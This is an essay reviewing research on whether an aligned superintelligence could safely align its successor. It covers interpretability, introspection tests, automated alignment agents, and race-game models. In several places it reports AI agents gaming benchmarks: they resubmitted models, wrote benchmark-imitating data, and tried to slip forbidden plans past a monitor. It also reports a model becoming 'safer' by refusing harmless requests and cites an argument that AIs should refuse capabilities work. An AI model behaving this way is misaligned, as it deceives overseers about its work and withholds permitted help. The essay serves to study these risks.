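Researchers can already make some limited changes of this kind. Arora and colleagues could change a model's answer by adjusting a small set of neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, then used those neurons to steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further.

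Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", in which developers train a model to lose dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which they discovered partly by reading the models' neurons. The models scored worse on questions about cyberattacks, so anyone who looked only at their answers might have thought the knowledge was gone. A guardian that tried to remove a bad goal from its successor could make the same mistake, but it would have a better chance of noticing if it could read the successor's neurons.

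None of these experiments makes a model generally more intelligent while holding its goals fixed. A network may not store its intelligence and its goals separately. What a system wants depends partly on what it can recognise, so a better understanding of people might change what it counts as helping them.

Even the researchers best placed to pursue a complete understanding of neural networks are not all aiming for it now. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term programme of fully explaining how networks work, towards research that should help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes it more important to look inside. The team changed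 course because other work was more urgent, which does not imply that the older aim is out of reach. But a guardian built in the next few years might well begin its work without fully understanding its own mind.

### Whether models can report their own states

The guardian might also learn about itself by noticing its own thoughts, which its human builders could not observe in the same way. An AI that could reliably report what it wanted would not need to study its weights from outside to find its goals. Ordinary self-reports are weak evidence that it has this ability. Yudkowsky and Soares asked ChatGPT how it would like to be different, and it said it wanted a better memory of past conversations. They point out that language models also report being hungry, or having met someone on holiday ten years ago.

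Jack Lindsey devised a stricter test in 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). The experimenter puts a concept into the model's activations and asks whether the model notices. In an example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenter records the model's activations on a text in capital letters and subtracts its activations on a control text. The difference, v, represents "all caps". The experimenter then changes the model's activations from h to h + αv during an unrelated conversation, where α sets the strength of the added pattern.

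*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells a model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asks whether it detects one. It grades noticing an injection separately from naming the concept. A model that had already started writing about an injected concept, such as capital letters, could guess that there had been an injection by reading its own words, so the interesting cases are those in which it reports the injection before the concept has affected the text.

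Claude Opus noticed an injected concept about one time in five and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without one, according to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026). Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald later tried 821 concepts on two open models. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026), reports that Qwen3-235B noticed up to 53.9 per cent of the injections and Llama 3.1 405B noticed 31.7 per cent, again with no false alarms. Naming an injected concept seems to be a different ability from noticing it. Injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it in answer to any question, so the model may name it correctly without having observed anything about itself.

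A model's self-reports can also depend on what it has read about itself. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model nearly always denied that anything had happened to it, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting the injection. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. The information its answers gave about which of nine concepts had been injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, compared with about 3.17 bits for perfect identification if the concepts were equally likely. So the model had information about its own state that it did not report by default, and even after reading the document it was far from naming the concepts reliably.

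Other researchers doubt that the models observe themselves at all. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models cannot reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from a change to their input text. The models may simply detect that something is odd, whatever its source. In another kind of test, models predict labels based on their own internal states, but simple classifiers given only the input text did just as well. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated a year's worth of injection tests on many models and calls the results "fairly messy". Shiller thinks other factors explain much of what looks like introspection in open models, but that researchers outside the leading companies cannot check the strongest candidates for introspection.

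Even a model that passed every one of these tests might not be able to report its goals. The experimenters inject a single strong concept for a short time, whereas a goal has been part of the network since training and would not stand out as unusual. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can report and deliberately use only a privileged set of their internal representations, while much more processing runs automatically. If some of the processing that determines the guardian's choices is automatic, the guardian could give a sincere but incomplete account of its goals. It would then have to study its own weights from the outside, as its builders did, and rely on being better at the research than they were.

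## What superhuman research ability gives

The argument that the guardian's task is easier also relies on the guardian being a better alignment researcher than any human, since a better researcher should solve more of the problem. But it could be better at thinking of methods, testing them quickly, or judging which ones worked, and these abilities do not help equally.

Suppose the guardian invents methods for aligning its successor one after another and uses the first that passes its checks. Let q be the share of its methods that would really work, t the chance that a working method passes, and f the chance that a faulty one passes. The chance that the method it uses is a working one is then

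qt / (qt + (1 − q)f).

Suppose 10 per cent of candidate alignment methods work (q), and the superintelligence accepts 90 per cent of those that work (t) and 10 per cent of those that don't (f). A method it accepts then has a 50 per cent chance of working. Cutting f to 1 per cent raises that chance to 91 per cent. Inventing and testing methods a thousand times faster, with q, t and f unchanged, leaves the chance at 50 per cent, because the superintelligence only finds a method it accepts sooner. To raise the chance, superhuman research ability has to bring better ideas or better judgement, and how much it improves judgement depends on the kind of work.

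### Work with a clear measure of success

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether an exact measure improved. In normal science, they judge whether an experiment was informative or a proof is correct, and they do this fairly well. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can do little except think about the work, and their record is much weaker. Alignment research includes all three kinds. Carlsmith hopes AIs will do a huge amount of the experimental work and that this will help people automate the conceptual part.

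The best evidence about AI systems as researchers comes from work where a score measures progress. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. A score of 0 means the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

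The agents' methods did not always work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues tried one of the better ones on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but also say that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the data and models they work with. Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem, which none of the human researchers had predicted. One trick was to change a single answer and work out the correct one from whether the score rose.

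### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks can measure: sycophancy, giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each one, they asked a team of automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose and test alignment methods, to train the behaviour out of a small open model.

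Each team has five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, which start from a literature survey written by other agents. An agent proposes a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. If the monitor approves, the agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and gets a score from a separate evaluator. It shares the result with the other agents and starts again. The search ends when the scores stop rising, or after 48 hours at most.

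The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed. If s₀ is the model's score before training and s its score afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1, this share is

(s − s₀) / (1 − s₀).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not do well by improving scores on only one.

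Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost all audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another over several turns.

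For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents did equally well whether or not they started from a human idea.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the humans. The humans could not test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of that many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average and the human proposals 20 per cent, but according to Anthropic, Claude's best method was only 20 per cent ahead of the best human proposal. AI agents have done less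 well on other research tasks. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), agents designed machine-learning methods for six tasks, and only 10 of 72 attempts, on three of the tasks, matched or beat the best human method.

Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating and excluded 39 of the 1,601 runs, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In 10, it wrote training data that imitated the benchmark, and in 8 it tried to get a forbidden plan past the monitor. A few runs involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard.

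An aligned guardian would not cheat on purpose, but it could fool itself in the same way. If it honestly tries 150 methods and believes the best score, that score is still partly due to luck. The guardian might also delegate work to less trustworthy agents. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, and it warns that future models may not.

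### Choosing what to measure

The agents did well partly because people had already chosen good measures. When Chen and colleagues told one team to improve a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap. Of two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and made the model 11.9 per cent worse on the other. Someone who saw only the first benchmark would have wrongly thought the team had fixed the failure.

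Something similar happened when 12 agents worked on a partly different set of ten problems, including misinformation and self-harm, all at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their highest combined score was 48, but the best attempt that passed every check scored 21.6. The model that scored 48 had become safer partly by refusing harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had foreseen this and added a check for it, so they rejected the model. Every attempt scoring between 21.6 and 48 failed the same check.

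Even with several good benchmarks, the last gains in score may add little safety. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods for reducing deception and audited four of them on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7, slightly worse than the middle one. For hidden instructions, the top-ranked method was only slightly safer than the middle one. These are too few methods to establish a pattern, but if it holds, a superhuman researcher might gain very little safety by topping every leaderboard.

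A guardian would have to choose the measures for its successor, as people did for these agents. It could anticipate many more ways for a measure to go wrong than people can, but a more capable successor would also have more ways to satisfy a measure without being safe.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The closest existing case to a guardian's handover is an early test in the same study. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early Opus is slightly more capable, scoring 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on an index that combines many capability tests. It had already received some training on alignment-relevant data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

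In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to align a model slightly more capable than itself. The best one used about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72 per cent.

The 65 per cent comes from the Petri audit score that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, and the audit covers only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues warn that the result does not directly apply to overall alignment. They did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, or whether the method damaged capabilities they had not measured. Some failures may have no benchmark because they are rare, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one.

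People also did much of the work that would fall to a guardian. They decided which failures mattered, set up the audit and added checks for models that refuse too much or notice they are being tested. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not change the training method. The capability gap was two points on an index, but a guardian that needs a successor to meet a new danger may need a much larger jump.

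In one respect, though, the study's task is harder than a guardian's. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues did not let the agents train a model on their own answers, because they wanted the improvement to come from the method. A guardian has good reason to use its own answers, since it already acts on the goals it wants to pass on, but it would also pass on its mistakes.

### Work that even experts judge badly

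Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are less hopeful, partly because of bad measures. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), they argue that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming.

They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, as proving a theorem does, and fuzzy if it does not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they cannot say exactly how. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when people systematically misjudge the answers, so that collecting more ratings does not help.

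In their account, an alignment programme has to end with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming. Two parts of this are hard to supervise. First, researchers cannot give an AI real power and wait to see whether it abuses that power, so they have to test substitutes, such as its honesty in an experiment, and judge how much the results reveal about what it would do with real power. Second, they have to combine many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

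Other sciences also contain such errors, and later work usually exposes them. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. That correction could take decades because the error endangered nobody. If people wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may release it before anyone finds the error. A guardian has the same problem with its successor, because however many experiments it runs, it may not be able to repeat the handover.

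### When the guardian is the reviewer

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in automated research could be harder to find than errors in human research. They have human reviewers in mind, and not all of their reasons apply to a guardian that reviews its own work.

A method for aligning a superintelligence may rely on arguments that no human can follow. The guardian can presumably follow its own arguments, so this problem remains mainly for the people it protects. If the guardian defers to them, it must either ask them to approve a successor for reasons they cannot assess or limit itself to methods it can explain. The second option may not be so bad at first. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking their agents' ideas than they would have spent thinking of them, although they expect future ideas to be harder to check.

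AI agents can also produce more research than people have time to read, and people in a hurry miss mistakes. The guardian can read as fast as it writes, so it need not hurry. It still has to work out how its results depend on one another, and that work grows faster than the reading does. A thousand studies form 499,500 pairs, and a group of studies can share a weakness that does not show up in any pair. The guardian could rely on a few decisive studies instead, but then its conclusions depend on how well it judges which studies are decisive.

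AIs may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model can see what the test is for. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test from details that a human reviewer would never check. The guardian would know to check them, because it can pick up such clues itself. But a mistake that came naturally to the guardian when it was writing may also seem natural when it reviews the work. A human reader would find the file name odd, and so might be better at catching this kind of mistake.

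If people reward an AI for research that looks right to them, it will learn to avoid the mistakes they notice, and the mistakes that remain will be the ones they miss. Nobody trains the guardian to convince itself, but it may have learned what good research looks like from human approval, and so learned to accept some of the errors its trainers accepted. It may also train other agents to help it and reward them for work it approves of. As those agents learn what passes, f in the formula above rises, and the guardian gets work that is wrong in ways it cannot see. Its builders were in the same position with their own AI assistants, although the guardian is harder to fool than they were.

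### Errors shared by copies

Correlated errors, the remaining reason, could be a bigger problem for a guardian than for people. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI is not scheming but all assume the same theory of how AIs behave.

Suppose the chance of scheming is 50 per cent before anyone reads the ten papers, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that, even after reading all ten, there is a one in ten chance that their shared theory is wrong, in which case they are no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 5 per cent, roughly fifty times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

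If a guardian copies itself to get more research done, the copies that review the work may share the same blind spots. If one reviewer misses a tenth of all flaws, three reviewers with unrelated blind spots will together miss only one flaw in a thousand. But three copies of the guardian, or even a million, may all miss the same tenth.

Current AI agents tend to have the same ideas. When Wen and colleagues let their agents choose their own directions, the agents soon settled on a few. Giving each agent a different direction prevented this and led to better scores. Chen and colleagues found that 98 per cent of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique. In another experiment, they gave five agents five different human ideas to start from, but within about 20 methods the team's ideas were no more varied than those of teams that had started from one idea or none.

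Agents that settle on the same idea may have agreed on what works rather than made the same mistake. Chen and colleagues found no link between how widely a team searched and how well it scored. *Athanor* (2026) describes a case closer to a shared blind spot, in which four agents worked together for 104 hours to turn a basic language model into a useful assistant. Within the first hour, all four were building on the same public collection of worked answers. They noticed problems with the format, length and difficulty of their data, but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. Their model still did slightly better than the version released by the company that made the original.

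Working in teams may have other drawbacks. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents with a common goal found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Salib's worry about large groups of copies may therefore apply even if every copy has good goals.

The guardian could try to make its reviewers different. Chen and colleagues did a simple version of this by rejecting any proposal that another AI did not find surprising enough. The resulting method did much better than the usual one in audits of power seeking but worse in audits of sycophancy. The guardian could go further and train reviewers on different data or give them a different design. But a reviewer different enough to have different blind spots may also have different goals, and then the guardian has to align the reviewer before relying on it to help align the successor.

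The guardian's builders had some of this variety without trying. Human researchers have different educations, work for rival organisations and often enjoy finding one another's mistakes. They also share biases, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, so their errors were never independent. But people are probably more varied than copies of one AI, so the guardian may well be worse off here than its builders were. It would be sensible to keep asking people for their opinions, even when it is much better at the research than they are.

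### Whether the guardian knows how good its judgement is

A superintelligence with imperfect judgement would be much safer if it knew how imperfect its judgement was, because it could then postpone a handover to its successor that looked too risky. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that current language models tend to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they are. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher quoted in the article, doesn't think this is necessarily deception, because the model may believe what it says at that moment. The researchers interviewed knew of no public benchmark that tests whether a model is ready to do safety research on its own.

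Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AIs on finished research whose results they have not seen. A guardian could do this on a large scale by training a version of itself without the results of some experiments, asking that version to predict them, and checking how often the predictions it makes with 90 per cent confidence are right. This would give the guardian a better idea of its own reliability than any human researcher has ever had. But finished research contains no case in which a superintelligence judged a stronger successor and someone later found out whether it was right. The guardian can therefore measure its judgement only on easier questions, and has to guess how much worse it is at judging a stronger successor.

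### Too capable to trust

Yudkowsky and Soares have a more basic objection to letting AIs solve the alignment problem. In a book passage that *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes, they argue that an AI of merely human ability could not solve the problem and, if honest, would say so. They think solving it takes an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses, which nobody should build or trust until the alignment problem is solved. People could therefore use such an AI's help only after they no longer needed it.

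The essay replies that people need only an AI they can trust with research tasks that last about a year. They could then run thousands of copies, which together would achieve more than any genius. A commenter objects that this assumes the aligned AI that the plan was supposed to produce. That seems right to me as a criticism of a plan for the present, or at least the reply needs to explain where the trust comes from.

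The comparison, however, assumes from the start that the guardian is aligned. The circle that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is a reason to think that people will never get an aligned guardian, so it is a reason to lower P₁, the humans' chance of success, but not the guardian's chance once it exists. If anything, their view favours the guardian. If solving alignment takes a mind beyond humanity's geniuses, the guardian has such a mind and its builders did not, so the difference in ability (A₁ − A₀) is very large.

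Yudkowsky and Soares's other argument is stronger against the guardian. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* says that people could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, or honest solutions from traps. The guardian does not have to worry about setting traps for itself. But Yudkowsky and Soares also describe developers who keep asking an AI for new ideas until the ideas are too complicated for them to find a flaw. This doesn't remove the flaws, and a guardian could do the same thing to itself without any dishonesty, by searching until it finds an argument it cannot fault.

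Greater intelligence may also stop helping at some point. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* compares alignment to an excavation. Enough workers with shovels can clear sand, but if there is bedrock underneath, no number of them will get through without a different kind of idea. A superintelligence might have that idea where people could not. The essay also suggests that no language model may ever be able to fully interpret another of similar capability, though it offers only an analogy with people trying to understand each other's thoughts. If that were true of minds in general, the guardian could keep getting better at research and never fully understand its successor, because the successor would always be at least as capable as the guardian.

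## What time and the absence of rivals give

A guardian that does not yet understand its successor can delay the handover, as long as nothing forces it to act. Ample time and the lack of rivals, two of the four premises in the case for "easier", could give the guardian three benefits. It may get more hours of thought before any given date, because it thinks quickly and can copy itself. It may also be free to postpone the handover, and it may have no competitor that gains from the delay.

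A system can have one of these benefits without the others. A guardian that runs a thousand times faster than a person and foresees a disaster a month away has about 83 years of thinking time but no way to postpone it. Two companies may each be free to stop tomorrow, but either would lose by stopping because the other would carry on.

Human developers are short of all three. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh recount the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In July the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). People would have to persuade companies and governments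 to accept that delay, whereas a guardian without rivals would have the time from the start.

### What a deadline costs

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a company that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to reach each level of capability no more than 12 months late, because a rival could overtake it after that. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers the risk from every later model. In Gan's scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling without this knowledge, so research has to halve the risk nearly six times. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the full reduction takes about 17 months. The company has at most 30 months, made up of 18 months for development at full speed and the 12 months of delay.

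Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan's figure comes from the AI Futures Project's judgements. If true productivity were below 57 per cent of that figure, the company could not keep both promises whatever it did. If it were a tenth of the figure, the safety work alone would take about 14 years. A guardian with no rival might have 14 years, so it could badly overestimate the pace of research and still finish, provided the research makes some progress.

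Gan also separates the danger of running the present system for another month (state hazard) from the danger of moving to a stronger one (step hazard). Slowing down adds months of state hazard and doesn't change the step hazard. An aligned guardian should have a low state hazard, so it can wait with little risk, but the handover becomes safer only through what the guardian learns while it waits. Human slowdowns have the same limitation. According to *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a well-used slowdown of 5 years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover far more than 10 years spent mostly on systems too weak to teach researchers much about later ones.

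### Conitzer's game

To study the effect of rivalry, Conitzer uses a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts it gains 1, but each process started causes expected damage r to both players. The damage is measured in units of the benefit, so r can be greater than 1. If neither player starts, both get 0.

If both start, the damage may add up to 2r. It may also stay at r, for instance if such processes either always end in ruin or never do, because a second one then adds no risk. The table shows the results for two values of r.

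| r | Do the risks add up? | Both start | Only one starts (starter, other) | What two rivals do | What a single actor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Yes | −1/2 each | 1/4, −3/4 | Both start | Starts and gets 1/4 |
| 3/4 | No | 1/4 each | 1/4, −3/4 | Both start | Starts and gets 1/4 |
| 3/2 | Yes | −2 each | −1/2, −3/2 | Neither starts | Does not start |
| 3/2 | No | −1/2 each | −1/2, −3/2 | Both start, or neither does | Does not start |

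When r is 3/4 and the risks add up, a player gains 1/4 by starting, whatever the other does. Both therefore start and end up worse off than if neither had, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the risks do not add up, the same choice leaves each player with 1/4, the same as a single actor would get.

When r is 3/2 and the risks add together, starting hurts the player that does it, so rivals hold back as a single actor would. If the risks do not add together, holding back makes sense only for a player that expects the other to hold back too. Once the other has started, joining in adds no further risk and raises a player's payoff from −3/2 to −1/2. Conitzer compares this to two people who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one lights candles, the other cannot save the house by going without. He thinks people could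 reach this situation out of habit, because they had always lit candles too small to be dangerous.

More generally, if the risks add up, rivalry makes both players worse off than doing nothing when r is between 1/2 and 1. If the risks do not add up, rivalry can still make both worse off when r is above 1 and each player expects the other to start. A guardian with no rivals avoids both problems, but it also has to care about everyone else, since a player that starts alone at r = 3/4 gains 1/4 while the other loses 3/4. A selfish system might accept that, but an aligned guardian would count the harm to people as part of r.

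### A single actor that misjudges the risk

A guardian with no rivals has an expected payoff of 1 − r if it starts, so it starts whenever it believes r is below 1. If it estimates r at 1/2 when r is really 3/2, it expects to gain 1/2 but faces an expected loss of 1/2, even without pressure from a rival.

When developers are rivals, one developer's mistake about the risk is more likely to matter, because the most optimistic developer decides for everybody. If ten developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the risk acceptable, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one does. A patient guardian could face the same problem without rivals. Suppose it reviews the question every year, has a 2 per cent chance each time of wrongly finding the risk acceptable, and goes ahead the first time it does. If its errors are independent, it has a 64 per cent chance of going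 ahead within 50 years. It could protect itself by requiring several reviews in a row to agree, but this works only if the reviews do not all repeat the same mistake.

Fudenberg and Koh study a gradual version of the choice, in which two firms keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. Advancing raises profits but may cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A monopolist stops when the proportional gain in profit from advancing no longer exceeds the rate of disaster. Two rivals always go at least that far. If each is slow to find out that the other has stopped, they may never stop, and disaster is then certain. Competition makes the risk worse in this model, but a monopolist also accepts some risk.

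### The tax on deference

The AIs that Redwood Research would trust to build their successors do have rivals, so taking time to be cautious puts them at a disadvantage. Redwood Research calls this burden the "deference-goodness tax", which is the effort that goes into keeping AIs safe to rely on (within the basin of good deference) as a share of the effort that goes into making them capable. Effort here means computing power, for both thinking and experiments.

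Suppose that reaching the next level takes C months of a project's computing power and the tax is τ. The project needs (1 + τ)C months, while a rival that skips the safety work needs only C, so the careful project needs a lead of τC months. If C is two months, a tax of 50 per cent requires a lead of one month, and a tax of 1,000 per cent requires a lead of 20 months.

The AIs do not need the whole lead at the start, because they can gain time as they go. They could publish alignment methods so that other projects become less dangerous, negotiate with foreign adversaries or sabotage them, and argue for policies that slow everyone down. They could also devote fewer resources to safety and accept more risk.

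Redwood Research tentatively estimates a better than 90 per cent chance of success with a month's lead and a good start, meaning that the first AIs are not scheming and do good work even on questions where nobody can check the answers. Several of its other views support this optimism. AIs no cleverer than top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast, which would give them two and a half years of thought in a month. They could use some of that time to improve their own judgement before building anything stronger. Redwood Research also expects the tax to fall as AI advances.

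For a guardian with no rivals, even a tax of 1,000 per cent only means a longer wait. But the 90 per cent figure does not apply directly to this case. Redwood Research wants to start with AIs barely capable enough for the job because it expects cleverer ones to be harder to align, and a guardian's successor would be far more capable than that. Redwood also warns that the AIs may find it hard to tell how much safety work is enough. With no deadline, a guardian has to decide for itself when to stop.

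### When an AI would pause

Salib argues that whether an AI would pause depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk that an improved system would have different goals, and aligning the improved system. There are six possible orders, and the two that begin with alignment lead to the same behaviour.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself at first, then pauses until it can align the result |
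| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without pausing |
| See the risk, improve, align | Does not improve itself until it can align the result |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it has both of the other abilities |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves itself without pausing once it is able to |

Salib thinks an AI will most likely recognize the risk of self-improvement before it can improve itself, and learn to align the result last. To recognize the risk, an AI needs to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs expert knowledge of machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than a capable and aligned one. People fit the same pattern. Most can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the technology,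 and none has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that AI progress will level off at roughly human ability if AIs can influence it.

A guardian would presumably have the first two abilities, so on Salib's account it should wait until it can align its successor. However, the guardian will stop waiting when it believes it has this ability. If that belief is wrong, it will go ahead just as confidently, even though it sees the danger. The ability also comes in degrees, since a method may work on a slightly stronger successor and fail on a much stronger one.

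### Whether AIs could agree to wait

Several AIs might race even if each wanted to pause. Salib thinks they could avoid this more easily than people can, because they might show one another their code or, if they are exact copies, predict one another's plans. There may also be very few of them at first. He concedes that showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it, which is a serious limitation while neural networks remain hard to interpret.

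*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that AIs have good reasons not to help build the systems that will replace them. A commenter replies that AIs would race for the same reasons people do. Each would expect another company's AI to go ahead anyway, and companies would favour AIs that hold convenient beliefs, such as that their current alignment methods probably work. Another commenter answers that people race largely because they are unsure how real the danger is, and that this uncertainty would shrink as AIs learned to think more clearly.

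Conitzer's game suggests that clearer thinking would not always be enough to prevent a race. Both players know the exact value of r, yet they race when r is 3/4 and the risks add up. If r is above 1 and the risks do not add up, they can both hold back, but each has to trust the other to do so. Seeing whether the other has stopped can help, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster detection can at first make an early stop less likely when trust is moderate, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop.

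Agreements may also weaken with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower who both keep to a 24-month pause. The chance of catastrophe falls from 80 per cent in a race to 6.7 per cent, or from 87 to 26.1 per cent if the period of rapid progress would last 36 months at full speed instead of 18. These percentages depend on the paper's assumptions about hazards. During the pause, the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months to less than 6, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. A single guardian has no such agreement to maintain. It also has less reason to fool itself about its alignment methods, because no company will replace it with a more optimistic model.

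### What could force an upgrade

The absence of rivals might not last. If computing power keeps growing, somebody may eventually be able to build a system as strong as the guardian. The guardian would then have to prevent this, overtake the new system or accept a rival. Preventing it could mean controlling what people are allowed to build, and a guardian that defers to people could do that only with their consent.

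Redwood Research lists other dangers that its AIs would have to handle, including foreign adversaries, terrorists with biological weapons, misaligned AIs from other projects and threats unrelated to AI. A superintelligence could probably deal with most of these without a successor. But if it couldn't handle one of them alone, it might be safest to hand over to a successor before it was confident that the successor was aligned.

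An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a handover today would fail with a probability of 40 per cent, and that study halves this probability every ten years. Suppose also that the guardian faces a steady yearly danger h of a disaster that it cannot stop but an aligned successor could. If it hands over after t years, when the probability of failure is p(t), its overall chance of success is

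e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t)).

If h is 0.1 per cent a year, the guardian should wait about 48 years, which gives it a 94 per cent chance of success. If h is 1 per cent, it should wait only about 17 years, and the chance falls to 74 per cent. If h is above about 4.6 per cent, it should hand over at once and accept a 60 per cent chance of success, even though it has no rivals.

Waiting can do harm even when there is no outside threat. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that for people now alive, the benefits often justify accepting a high chance of catastrophe. This argument should be weaker for a second superintelligence. If the guardian can already cure most diseases, a successor would add less, so the same damage would be larger relative to the benefit (Conitzer's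 r would be higher). The guardian should therefore be more reluctant to proceed than its builders were.

People might still order the superintelligence to proceed. Redwood Research worries that a company could ignore its AI's advice to slow down, or tell it to go almost as fast as possible. A superintelligence that obeys people could then no longer delay, although it would be better placed than any human adviser to explain the danger.

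Competition could also arise among copies of the guardian. If the guardian divides its work among copies that each want their own task to succeed, as Salib fears they might, each copy may want the next upgrade for itself. Two copies with enough computing power to upgrade independently would face the same situation as Conitzer's two players. The guardian could avoid this by making upgrade decisions centrally.

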